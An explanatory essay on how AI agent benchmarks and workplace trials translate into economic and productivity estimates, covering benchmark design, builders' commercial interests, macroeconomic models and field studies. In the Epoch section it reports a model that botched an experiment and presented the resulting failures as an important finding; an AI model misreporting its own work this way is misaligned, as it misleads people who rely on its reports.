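If an agent could do 75.5% of the core work (the September score on APEX-Agents) and nothing else, it could do about 35% of the job. The true figure could be higher, since agents can also write routine emails and fill in forms. It could also be lower, because APEX-Agents' tasks aren't a random sample of core work and much of the information used in the analysis comes from meetings.

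### Messy records and unstated problems

*DAYJOB* (Finley, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) tries to restore some of what earlier tests removed by giving agents a short request and a large folder of documents, some of them irrelevant, out of date or contradictory. The agent has to work out what the person needs, and the request often doesn't mention the main problem. The benchmark has 50 healthcare tasks and 80 finance tasks. The average request is 49 words long in healthcare and 81 in finance, compared with 337 in GDPval. The agent gets about 20 files in healthcare and 26 in finance, compared with one or two in GDPval.

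In one finance task, a colleague is about to send a new client the first reports on its fund, and asks whether anything should stop them from going out. One share price came from a screen that showed it in South African cents, but someone entered it as rand, so a holding worth about $260,000 appears to be worth $26 million. The agent has to find the error, calculate its size and advise the colleague to hold the reports. It also fails if it raises certain false alarms, such as questioning a correct price for a company that has just split its shares. This rule is sensible because an agent that flags everything would leave the colleague to do all the checking.

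Claude Opus 5.5 did best, passing 24.7% of attempts in healthcare and 23.9% in finance. Half of the 30 models and settings tested passed less than 1% in healthcare.

However, an agent passes a task only if it meets every criterion, and the typical task has about 50. An agent with an independent 97% chance of meeting each criterion would pass only 22% of such tasks. When Finley and colleagues required only 90% of the criteria, Claude Opus 5.5's results rose to 62.4% in healthcare and 58.3% in finance.

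A lower threshold also has a problem, because an agent could pass despite a serious mistake when all criteria count equally. The fund task has 20 criteria, so an agent could give the wrong advice about releasing the reports and still reach 95%. Weighting the criteria by importance would help, since a missed formatting rule shouldn't count as much as a $26 million mistake. The judge, Claude Opus 4.8, could also affect the ranking, since it comes from the same developer as the first-place model.

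DAYJOB restores the untidy documents, but its instructions tell the agent to do its best without asking questions. In one healthcare task, a clinician wants to send home a patient with what looks like Bell's palsy, a usually harmless facial weakness. The patient also has neck pain and slightly slurred speech, which could mean a torn artery, and the notes don't record whether the patient can move their forehead. A clinician who noticed the omission could ask the patient to raise their eyebrows, but the agent can only point out that the information is missing.

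### What the builders sell

Most of the organisations behind these benchmarks have a financial interest in the results:

| Organisation | Benchmark | Business |
|---|---|---|
| Mercor | APEX-Agents | Expert-written data, agents for companies |
| Surge AI | DAYJOB | Expert-written data |
| Scale AI | Remote Labor Index (with the Center for AI Safety) | Data for AI developers |
| Snorkel AI | Agents' Last Exam (as a funder) | Data for AI developers |
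| SemiAnalysis | GDPx | Research subscriptions |
| OpenAI | GDPval, SWE-Lancer | AI models |
| HSG | xbench | Investments in AI companies |

Companies that sell models benefit when their models score well, while companies that sell training data benefit when models do badly at valuable work, because developers then have a reason to buy more data. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents*, for example, advertises more than 50,000 ready-made tasks from the same network of experts that built its benchmark, APEX-Agents. If a developer buys these tasks and its model then scores higher on APEX-Agents, the model may have become better at banking in general, or only at the kind of task that Mercor's experts write.

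GDPx has a similar connection, although SemiAnalysis itself sells research. Fourteen companies supplied the tasks, and Kan and colleagues credit start-ups that build training environments for AI with much of the recent improvement in specialised benchmarks. A company that sells training material can advertise it by publishing a test that the best models fail.

Mercor's coverage map also suits its business, since a finding that benchmarks miss 90% of working hours suggests that many more tasks are needed. But Wang and colleagues, who work at universities, also found large gaps using a different set of benchmarks, so Mercor's interest doesn't explain the general result. That interest is still a reason to be careful with the exact figure, which depends on Mercor's choice of 29 benchmarks and its five-prompt rule.

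Outsiders can check whether the tasks and marking are fair if the builders publish the tasks and rubrics. Finley and colleagues released 100 of DAYJOB's 130 tasks with their rubrics and the software that runs the test. Sun and colleagues published only about a tenth of their tasks and plan to replace them regularly, to keep developers from training on them. For the private tasks, readers have to trust the builders or an independent auditor.

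## What a dollar figure can say about productivity

Even when a benchmark's tasks are realistic and its marking is fair, readers have to decide what its dollar figure measures. They can mistake it for what a human would have charged, what the result is worth to the client, what the buyer saves after all costs, or what the economy gains.

### One lease review, four amounts

Suppose a shop owner is about to sign a ten-year lease. A lawyer who charges $400 an hour would need five hours to review it. The owner hasn't noticed a clause that makes the tenant pay for a new roof. The roof has a 10% chance of failing during the lease, and a new one would cost $120,000, so finding the clause and getting it removed is worth about $12,000.

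An agent can do the review for $20. A lawyer then spends an hour checking it. One review in five is so poor that the lawyer has to start again, which adds an hour on average. The owner pays for two hours of a lawyer's time instead of five, and saves 3 × $400 − $20 = $1,180.

The economy gains three hours of a lawyer's time, and their value depends on what the lawyer does next. If the lawyer finds other work worth $250 an hour, the gain is 3 × $250 − $20 = $730. The remaining $450 of the owner's saving is income the lawyer lost.

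| Quantity | Amount |
|---|---|
| What a lawyer would have charged | $2,000 |
| What the review is worth to the owner | $12,000 |
| What the owner saves by using the agent | $1,180 |
| What the economy gains | $730 |

Economic-value benchmarks usually report the first amount. The owner would have got the second, $12,000, from the lawyer's review too, though someone selling the agent might prefer to report it. The $12,000 matters mainly when the agent does worse than the lawyer. If using the agent made the owner ten percentage points more likely to miss the clause, the expected loss would rise by $1,200, which is more than the saving.

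### Why today's price stops applying

Suppose shop owners buy 100,000 of these reviews a year, for $200 million in total, and an agent passes 60% of them on a benchmark. That pass rate doesn't establish that the agent could earn 60% of the total, or $120 million a year. Readers could make the same kind of estimate from xbench's value equation, which multiplies an agent's maturity by the value of a task and the demand for it.

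But a review costs $2,000 because lawyers' time is scarce. If several companies sell agents that can do one at a cost of $20, competition might push the price down to $50. The 60,000 reviews would then bring in $3 million. To earn $120 million at that price, the companies would have to sell 2.4 million reviews. The shop owners would get most of the benefit, so low revenue wouldn't mean that the agents had created little value.

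Similarly, computers are now everywhere, but slides from Stanford (2026) show that information technology has accounted for only a few per cent of US output since the 1980s because computer prices fell so fast.

The price of AI is harder to measure. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models and adjusted them for quality using benchmark scores. The quality-adjusted price fell by 0.73 log points a year, or about 52%. But the price per completed task stopped falling, because newer models use more tokens per task to write out long chains of reasoning. The $20 in the lease example might therefore still be $20 a year later, even if the developer keeps cutting the price per token.

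Zhu also repeated the analysis without the benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data. The ranking of models hardly changed (0.998, where 1 is a perfect match), but the estimated yearly price change moved by 0.49 log points. This suggests that stable rankings, which benchmark builders often cite as evidence that a benchmark is sound, aren't enough evidence when someone converts the scores into economic statistics.

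Replacement cost can also understate the gain, because a lower price attracts people who didn't buy the work before. Suppose another 200,000 shop owners sign their leases without a review because one would be worth only $1,000 to each of them. With the agent, a checked review costs $820 (two hours of a lawyer's time plus $20), so they buy it and each gains $180. A calculation based on the existing 100,000 reviews would leave out this gain, which totals $36 million a year.

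Valuing the new reviews at $2,000 each, or $400 million in total, would also be wrong, because these owners had already decided that a review wasn't worth $2,000. The human price is a reasonable upper limit for work that people could have bought and didn't, but not for work that nobody could have done in time, such as comparing 10,000 supplier contracts the night before a merger.

The new customers also leave lawyers with more work than they had before the agent. The original 100,000 reviews took 500,000 hours of lawyers' time. With the agent, 300,000 reviews at two hours each take 600,000 hours. Without the new customers, lawyers would have only 200,000 hours of work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise says that productivity gains in general can raise employment or wages if demand grows enough, but that employers may cut them if it doesn't.

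### From one task to the economy

Economists have a standard way to get from savings on single tasks to a gain for the whole economy. It is called Hulten's theorem, after a 1978 paper by Charles Hulten, and Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, applied a version of it to AI. The gain is roughly:

gain = affected tasks' share of total cost × average saving on those tasks

If a company spends 20% of its budget on a task and the task becomes 10% cheaper, the company frees 2% of its budget. The theorem extends this to an economy in which companies buy from one another.

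GDPval's cost ratios show how much the saving depends on review. Suppose tasks like GDPval's make up 20% of what employers spend on an occupation. A ratio of 1.18 means that the task costs 1/1.18 of what it did, a saving of about 15%. The results for GPT-5 are:

| How the expert uses GPT-5 | Cost ratio | Saving on the task | Saving on the occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, with review | 1.18 | 15.3% | 3.1% |
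| Repeated attempts, with review | 1.63 | 38.7% | 7.7% |
| No review | 474 | 99.8% | 20.0% |

The same model saves 3% of the occupation's cost if someone checks its work and 20% if no one does. As with GDPval's speed estimates, the figure for repeated attempts is probably too high. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated a ratio of 0.90 for GPT-4o with one attempt and review, which would raise the occupation's cost by 2.2%.

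Once the work is nearly free, making it cheaper barely increases the savings. Cutting GPT-5's price to a tenth would raise the 20.0% saving by less than 0.05 percentage points. These savings also apply to only one occupation. If its wages were 1% of all costs in the economy, the 3.1% saving would be a national gain of about 0.03%.

### The tasks that hold up the rest

If lease reviews take up 20% of a lawyer's week, an agent that did them instantly and perfectly would let the lawyer serve at most 25% more clients, because negotiations, meetings and court take up the other 80%. Benchmarks rarely test these bottlenecks, so an employer can learn little from a high score about how soon the lawyer would hit that limit.

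Anthropic gives the example of a home inspector, who can write reports faster with AI but still has to travel to every house. Similarly, *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found that coding agents made programmers at 718 firms faster, but that code review held back the firms' output.

How much bottlenecks matter depends on what economists call the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily people shift towards a task that has become cheap. With an elasticity of 0, they need every task in fixed proportions, as a car needs four wheels. With an elasticity of 1, they buy so much more of the cheap task that they keep spending the same share of their money on it. If a task makes up 20% of costs and becomes r times cheaper, and σ is the elasticity, the cost of producing a unit of output falls to this fraction of its old level:

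(0.8 + 0.2 × r^(σ − 1))^(1/(1 − σ))

When σ is 1, the formula becomes 1/r^0.2. The table shows how much more output the same money buys with GDPval's two ratios:

| Elasticity | 1.18 times cheaper | 474 times cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.1% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 3.3% | 53% |
| 1 | 3.4% | 243% |

For the small saving, the elasticity hardly matters, and Hulten's theorem is a good approximation. For the large one, the result ranges from 25% to 243% depending on the elasticity. Economists who expect modest savings can therefore ignore the elasticity, but the forecasts of those who expect AI to make much of today's work nearly free depend almost entirely on it. Published estimates of the elasticity range from below 1 to above 1, so the evidence doesn't settle which value to use.

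Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call the slow tasks "weak links", and their results support both sides of the argument. Machines' productivity at individual tasks has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than people's, so moving a task from people to machines keeps raising productivity for decades. According to a Princeton (2026) summary of the paper, automation accounts for about half of past economic growth. But the tasks left to people then limit total output. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites the paper for a forecast that output will be only 4% higher by 2040, and argues that weak links account for most of the disagreement between the two groups.

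Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, concludes that growth will speed up only after the vast majority of weak links have been automated. This is a strong reason to expect a delay but a weaker reason to expect a permanent limit, because the limit would last only as long as AI cannot do some important tasks. The tasks that stay scarce should also become more valuable. If agents produce many more lease reviews, the price of an hour of a good lawyer's checking may rise above $400, reducing the savings in the earlier example.

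Adding up savings task by task can also understate the gain. Suppose a lawyer reviews a lease in three one-hour steps: finding the unusual clauses, comparing them with the law, and drafting changes. If an agent does each step separately and the lawyer takes 40 minutes to check each one, the saving is 20 minutes per step, or an hour in total. If the agent does all three in a row and the lawyer spends 50 minutes checking only the final draft, the saving is 130 minutes.

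*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) models this mathematically. As AI improves, the benefit of further improvement shrinks for a while, then usually jumps when it becomes worthwhile to hand over a neighbouring step as well. A benchmark that tests the three steps separately would miss the jump. In *How and when does AGI transform the economy?*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) make a related argument about whole organisations. They expect economic transformation to depend on how well agents coordinate, which tests of a single agent don't measure.

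### Acemoglu's 0.66% and the replies to it

Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity (TFP), which is output relative to the labour and capital used, by 0.66% over ten years. That is about 0.07% a year. The number is the product of four inputs:

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066

AI could help with tasks that make up 20% of GDP, and using it would be profitable for 23% of those tasks. Where it is profitable, AI would save 27% of the labour cost, and labour accounts for 53.5% of the value of such work.

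A benchmark like GDPval mostly provides evidence about the third input. Replacing the 27% with GPT-5's saving of 15.3% gives 0.38%. Replacing it with 99.8%, which assumes the work is almost free and nobody has to check it, still gives only 2.5%. This is a useful check on claims that a high score implies an economic boom, though the inputs aren't independent, because far more than 23% of the work would be profitable to hand over if it were nearly free.

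Acemoglu thought even this estimate might be too high, because it rests on studies of tasks that are easy for AI to learn. Many other tasks depend heavily on context and have no objective measure of success. In the 2024 draft, allowing for these tasks lowered the estimate from 0.71% to less than 0.55%. Benchmarks mostly leave out the same kinds of task, so their scores may also be too optimistic.

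The most direct reply came in 2024 from the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who used the same formula and got 6.8%. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets their inputs beside Acemoglu's and those of Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, who consider three scenarios for the years to 2030:

| Estimate | Tasks affected | Share of those done with AI | Saving | Labour share | TFP gain |
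|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% | 23% | 27% | 53.5% | 0.66% in 10 years |
| Aghion and Bunel | 60% | 50% | 40% | 57% | 6.8% in 10 years |
| Korinek, modest | 20% | 20% | 30% | 60% | 0.7% in 6 years |
| Korinek, substantial | 30% | 40% | 45% | 60% | 3.1% in 6 years |
| Korinek, extreme | 50% | 60% | 80% | 60% | 13.4% in 6 years |

(Korinek and colleagues measure the saving in logarithms, so their 80% means that the cost falls by 55%.)

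Aghion and Bunel's estimate is ten times Acemoglu's, although no single input differs by more than a factor of three. Of their inputs, the 40% saving is the hardest to defend with experiments, because it requires workers to produce 67% more per hour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a usual range of 15–30% for experiments in real workplaces and 20–60% for controlled studies. Those experiments tested older models, so they may understate the savings from current ones. Aghion and Bunel's argument that AI will reach more than 20% of the economy's work is stronger.

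*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) tries to account for better models. It extrapolates from experiments with consultants, data analysts and managers to an average productivity boost of 175% on affected tasks, and estimates 20% productivity growth over ten years. But the calculation appears to use the 175% as if it were a cost saving. Someone 175% more productive needs 36% of the original time, a saving of 64%. With that correction, the estimate falls to about 7%, close to Aghion and Bunel's.

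In November 2025, Anthropic used 100,000 conversations with its model Claude to estimate a TFP gain of 1.1% a year, about 16 times Acemoglu's figure. Claude estimated how long each task would have taken without AI, and put the average time saved at 80%. On 1,000 software tasks with recorded times, its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the real times, close to the 0.50 for the developers' own estimates. But the conversations don't show how long people spent checking and correcting Claude's work afterward. Anthropic measured savings in logarithms, which counts an 80% saving as 1.61 instead of 0.80. This is appropriate if the elasticity is 1, but overstates the gain if bottlenecks are serious.

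Two months later, Anthropic roughly halved its forecast after counting how often Claude failed, which happened more on complex work, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*. Halving the TFP estimate leaves about 0.55% a year, still eight times Acemoglu's estimate and close to the 0.71 percentage points a year that Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), a blog post about Acemoglu's draft, called plausible.

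Korinek and colleagues project the largest gains, with GDP in 2030 1.6%, 8.3% or 32% higher than without AI, depending on the scenario. These figures are larger than the TFP gains partly because businesses would also add capital. Their model includes bottlenecks, with an elasticity of 0.5, and its extreme results come from how much work AI takes over. According to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), AI would do 4%, 12% or nearly a third of the economy's work by 2030. The researchers wrote the paper for Anthropic's own institute, but they attach no probabilities to the scenarios. Charles Jones co-wrote both this paper and the one on weak links, which shows how much the same economist's results can change with the assumptions.

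Some critics of small productivity estimates argue that the largest gains will come from faster research, which Acemoglu's formula leaves out. Korinek and colleagues included this effect and found that it raised labour productivity by well under 1% by 2030, even in the extreme scenario, because physical work such as laboratory experiments limits the pace of research. They call this a likely lower bound, since their model omits some ways better research could speed up automation.

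So far the statistics look more like Acemoglu's forecast. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), found that AI had only small effects on national productivity growth, and attributed the recent rise in that growth to causes older than generative AI. Most firms were using AI lightly or not at all. But Korinek and colleagues' three scenarios hardly differ before the end of 2027, so small effects in 2026 would also be expected under the extreme scenario.

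## What happens when agents do real work in organisations

Forecasts of what AI will add to the economy depend on how much time people save after checking and correcting its work. Researchers can measure this in workplaces, and much of their evidence comes from programming, where agents spread early and projects keep a record of every change.

### When maintainers review code that passed its tests

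An agent succeeds on SWE-bench Verified if its change to a project's code passes the tests. In a real project, a maintainer (one of the programmers who look after the code) also reads the change and decides whether to merge it into the official version. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, asked maintainers to make that decision about agents' work. According to METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), they would have turned down roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project.)

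Four maintainers reviewed 296 changes to three projects, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. The agents that wrote them dated from mid-2024 to the second half of 2025. The share of changes that maintainers would merge was on average 24 percentage points lower than the automated score, according to daily.dev, a news site for programmers.

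Maintainers sometimes reject good work, so METR also had them review human-written changes. If they would merge 80% of the human changes and 40% of the agents' changes, for example, the agents' rate relative to the human standard would be 40/80, or 50%. METR's estimate of roughly half already includes this adjustment for maintainers' inconsistent decisions.

Some of the rejected changes broke unrelated code or didn't do their main job, so the tests had missed a real fault. Others were just badly written. These problems probably take different amounts of work to fix, since a maintainer may be able to tidy clumsy code in ten minutes, while a hidden fault can take longer to find than the original bug took to fix.

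Each agent had only one attempt, whereas a human developer would read the maintainer's comments and try again, so METR doesn't present the result as a limit on what agents can do. If comments led to acceptable fixes for half of the rejected changes, maintainers would merge 75% of the changes that passed the tests, but they would also have spent time writing the comments. Today's agents may also do better. METR found some evidence that maintainers' acceptance rates had risen more slowly than test scores, though daily.dev notes that this finding is weaker than the main one.

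Benchmark builders have begun to test directly whether maintainers would accept an agent's code. In June 2026, the AI company Cognition released FrontierCode (AI Beat, 2026). More than 20 maintainers spent over 40 hours each building its tasks, and each task has a rubric written by the project's maintainer. The rubric covers six aspects of quality, including whether the new code works and whether it breaks what worked before. This should bring scores closer to maintainers' real decisions, but the benchmark does not measure how long a maintainer takes to decide, which determines whether the agent saved any work.

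### Two trials that timed developers

METR has also timed developers with and without AI. In its latest trial, reported in February 2026, developers who had taken part in an earlier trial needed an estimated 18% less time when they could use AI, and newly recruited developers needed an estimated 4% less. Both margins of error include zero.

| Trial | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
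|---|---|---|---|
| 2026, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 2026, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |
| 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a well-known trial in which AI increased the time developers took to complete tasks by 19%. The 16 developers brought 246 tasks from projects they had worked on for about five years on average, and the researchers decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

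The tools have changed so much that this result is now mostly of historical interest, but the developers' mistaken belief is still relevant because many companies judge AI by asking their staff how much time it saves.

METR had trouble recruiting developers for the 2026 trial because they had come to depend on AI. According to *AI made developers slower, then December happened* (2026), a blog post about the trials, developers increasingly refused to take part if they might have to work without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably led more developers to refuse.

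Developers also chose which tasks to submit, and this can hide a large gain. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take an hour without AI. An agent halves the time on five and makes no difference to the rest, so it cuts the total from 10 hours to 7.5, a saving of 25%. If the developer won't risk having to do the five faster tasks without AI and submits only the others, the trial will show no saving.

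The 2025 trial may have had a milder form of the same problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant recalls holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to do without AI. The developer also held back large, open-ended projects because neatly defined tasks suited the study better, but thought AI might have helped more with those projects. One person's account can't show how much this changed the average.

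METR concludes that AI probably sped up experienced developers by late 2025, but that this trial can't show by how much. It is redesigning the study. One option is to randomise developers instead of tasks. Developers then couldn't save the best tasks for the days with AI, but they could still refuse to join.

METR also published a survey in May 2026 that asked people separately how much faster AI tools made them around March and how much more value they produced. The two answers can differ a lot. Suppose an agent lets a programmer write ten small tools in the time that two used to take. The programmer is five times as fast, but if colleagues used both of the earlier tools and use only three of the new ones, the company has gained one useful tool rather than eight. METR warns that people find it hard to answer such quantitative questions accurately, and the 2025 trial is a good example of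 this.

### Gains in company records, and little change in pay

Other field experiments have found clearer gains, mostly with simpler tools than today's agents. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined three randomised trials with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. Some got access to GitHub Copilot, which at the time suggested code while they typed. Those who used it completed 26% more tasks. The standard error was about 10 percentage points, so the data are consistent with gains from roughly 6% to 46%.

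Less experienced developers used Copilot more and gained more from it, which may help to explain the contrast with METR's 2025 trial. METR's developers already knew their code very well, so they had less to learn from a suggestion. The two studies also measured different things. Cui and colleagues counted pull requests, and a developer can raise that number by splitting the same work into smaller pieces. METR's merge study is another reason for caution, because finished code isn't always good.

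Output per hour is a better measure when each unit of output is useful by itself. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, used the records of a company that gave 5,172 customer-support workers an AI assistant in stages. The assistant suggested replies, which workers could use or ignore. With it, they resolved 15% more customer problems per hour on average. Less experienced workers improved in speed and quality, while the most experienced became slightly faster but their quality fell a little.

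This 15% already accounts for the time spent checking, because the workers read and corrected the suggestions during the same hours. GDPval's speed figures need a separate deduction for review, which lowered the speedup from 90-fold to 1.12-fold. But a restructuring plan takes longer to check than a two-sentence reply, which a worker who handles many similar questions can check in seconds.

Such a gain may have little effect on pay or hours. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces in late 2023 and 2024, and linked their answers to national records. The workers were in 11 occupations that AI seemed likely to affect, such as accounting and teaching. They reported saving about 3% of their time on average. Yet AI chatbots had no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours in any of the occupations,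 and the researchers could rule out average effects larger than 1%.

In a 37-hour week, 3% is a little over an hour. A teacher who saves an hour on worksheets might spend it on marking or go home slightly less tired, and neither would change the records of earnings and hours. Those records also can't show whether the employer got more or better work for the same pay. So the Danish study is strong evidence against large early effects on pay and employment, but weaker evidence against a small gain in output. It also covers chatbots, which left people to do most of the work themselves.

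Jabarian and Henkel's experiment with AI job interviewers came closer to testing an agent, because the AI conducted whole interviews and the researchers tracked the results through to hiring. Few experiments with agents follow the work that far.

### How often agents finish OpenAI's research tasks

OpenAI's researchers now give agents a lot of their own work, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, tracks the results. The headline figure is an estimated success rate for tasks that agents finished without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the figures for two lengths of task:

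| Time a person would need (estimated) | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also depended on the type of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. A manager could learn little about either type of work from an average across all research.

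These tasks have an advantage over benchmark tasks because somebody needed the work done. However, researchers choose which tasks to give the agents, and OpenAI warns that their choices may have changed between March and October. Suppose agents succeed at 80% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones throughout the year. If easy tasks made up 5% of the work in March and 43% in October, the success rate would rise from 23% to 46% without any improvement in the agents. Researchers could instead have given better agents harder work, in which case the doubling would understate the progress. OpenAI could distinguish between these explanations by giving October's agents a sample of March's tasks.

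As with GDPval, whether an agent with a 46% success rate saves time depends on how long its work takes to check. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, and the researcher redoes every failure from scratch. The agent then saves an average of 83 minutes (46% of three hours) before checking. If checking takes longer than that, the researcher would do better without the agent. At a success rate of 25%, the limit falls to 45 minutes. Monitoring of a training run may be easy to check, since a false alarm usually becomes obvious, but an error in code that serves millions of users may not be easy to find.

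This gives no credit for unfinished work, but an agent that does most of a task and then needs one sentence of advice may still save the researcher two hours.

The agents are also expensive. In October the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, which would come to $600,000 over 250 working days. Researchers at the 90th percentile used $23,000 a day. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower than its list prices, but another company would pay closer to list price.

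### Why more use doesn't mean more value

The median researcher's daily use rose 62% in one month. OpenAI gives several possible reasons, including a shift to more expensive models and changes in how the models and their harnesses behave, so the rise does not necessarily show that the agents became much more valuable. An agent that thinks for longer before giving the same answer, for example, raises total use by using more tokens, but its answer is no more useful.

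The same difficulty affects a broader OpenAI finding, reported in December 2026, that gains on benchmarks go together with faster growth in business use. This is useful evidence that benchmarks measure something customers care about, but a new model usually arrives with publicity and new features as well as higher scores, and any of these could increase use.

AI use is also an input, like the hours a company pays for. Suppose two law firms want 20 acceptable contract summaries. One firm's agent gets each summary right the first time, so the firm pays for 20 attempts. The other firm's agent succeeds one time in five, so that firm pays for about 100 attempts and has to check them all. The second firm uses about five times as much AI but gains less from it, and its use may fall when its agent improves.

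Continued payment is better evidence of value than use alone, because a company that keeps paying for an agent presumably expects it to be worth the price. But companies may keep paying for a year or two because they are still experimenting or afraid of falling behind. To measure realised value, a company would have to compare the value of the work customers accepted from similar teams with and without the agent, after subtracting the cost of checking and the agent's fees.

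OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their best coding agents. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff. This measures value more directly than a count of tokens does, and the answers suggest that the researchers find the agents very useful. But they didn't have to give anything up, and they work for the company that makes the agents.

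### Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own work

Epoch AI, which runs the Capabilities Index, has tested models on work its own staff do. In the latest round, published in November 2026, none of six models met the standard Epoch sets for its employees (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest-ranked models on the index.

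Epoch published more detail about the previous round, in October. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks given to six models, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the items on Epoch's rubrics on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, point out that this is still a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task if an employee had handed it in.

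A score of 65% also doesn't mean that 65% of the work is done, because the remaining items may be the hardest. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other models. It set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return any answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Correcting this would mean repeating the experiment and rewriting the conclusion, and someone who didn't notice the error might publish it.

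Models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgment or learning a style from examples. Claude Fable 5.1 received many samples of Epoch's graphics but still produced a chart cluttered with too much information, while an Epoch designer given the same task made a simple one.

In February, Epoch researcher Anson Ho tried to automate his own job, and AI failed every task. Claude Fable 5.1 can now usually make an acceptable basic chart on its first try. Epoch has partly automated that step in its daily work and removed the task from the test. Removing it makes sense for a test of what remains to be automated, but the score then leaves out some of the progress. If the 11 remaining tasks average 65%, a twelfth with full marks would have raised the average to 68%.

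Epoch's test has 11 tasks from one research organisation, so it can't represent office work in general. It is still informative because the staff who ran it know the models well and would benefit from handing over work. Their habits or lack of skill therefore probably don't explain the failures.

### What national productivity data show

If agents were saving most companies a lot of time, the gains should eventually appear in national statistics. Any such gains are hard to see so far, partly because the AI boom affects the economy in other ways. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) separates the boom's effect on demand from its effect on productivity. Furman, a Harvard economist and former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, used the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate what would have happened without the data-centre boom.

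By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment had risen above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP. About one percentage point of that went on imported equipment, which doesn't add to US output. The building boom therefore raised GDP by only about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the effect of the accompanying rise in share prices. These figures don't measure how good agents are, because building a data centre adds to GDP whether its computers do useful work or stand idle.

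Furman leaves productivity out of the simulation but believes that AI has begun to raise it slightly, though he calls the signs "debatable and not large". In July he had told Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet, that AI might have added roughly half a percentage point to US productivity in total since 2019. Productivity grew an average of 2.1% a year over that period, or about 14% altogether, so AI would account for a small part of the increase.

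His explanation is that companies are at different stages. Most haven't used AI on a large scale. Some have hired people to work out how to use it and have nothing to show for it yet, which lowers their productivity. Perhaps 10% have found a way to gain a lot. Suppose those 10% produce 20% more per hour, while another 30% of companies, still experimenting, produce 5% less. If all companies are the same size, the average gain is:

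0.10 × 20% − 0.30 × 5% = 0.5%

An average this small could therefore hide large gains at some companies. Economists call a dip in productivity followed by a rise a J-curve. This pattern is a good reason not to dismiss AI because of early statistics, but it could also be used to explain away poor results if the rise never came. Records from companies that started early would be better evidence, because those companies should by now be moving from losses to gains if the pattern holds.

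Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, reads the figures more pessimistically. He told Yicai that US labour productivity growth in 2024 and 2025 didn't come from total factor productivity, which he said had fallen in 2026. A fall over a few months is weak evidence, since statisticians often revise such figures, but it does make AI a less likely explanation for the recent growth.

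Carollo and colleagues see some effect on workers early in their careers and in a few narrow occupations, but think that most of the transition is still ahead. They also think AI will probably have large and lasting effects on productivity eventually. Furman forecasts that annual productivity growth could rise from 1.5% to about 2.5%, far below the 10% that he says some people in Silicon Valley hope for.

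### Whether organisations or capabilities set the pace

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative but expect the transition to be gradual even if AI keeps improving quickly. They argue that human and organisational change, more than capability, will set the pace of its effects. For instance, even with a better model, a bank that wants agents to write its credit memos still has to decide who signs them, who is responsible for a bad loan and what its analysts should do instead.

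Furman's finding that most companies haven't used AI at scale fits this argument, since those companies could buy the same models as everyone else. The argument also fits the firms Chen and Stratton studied, where code review held back output.

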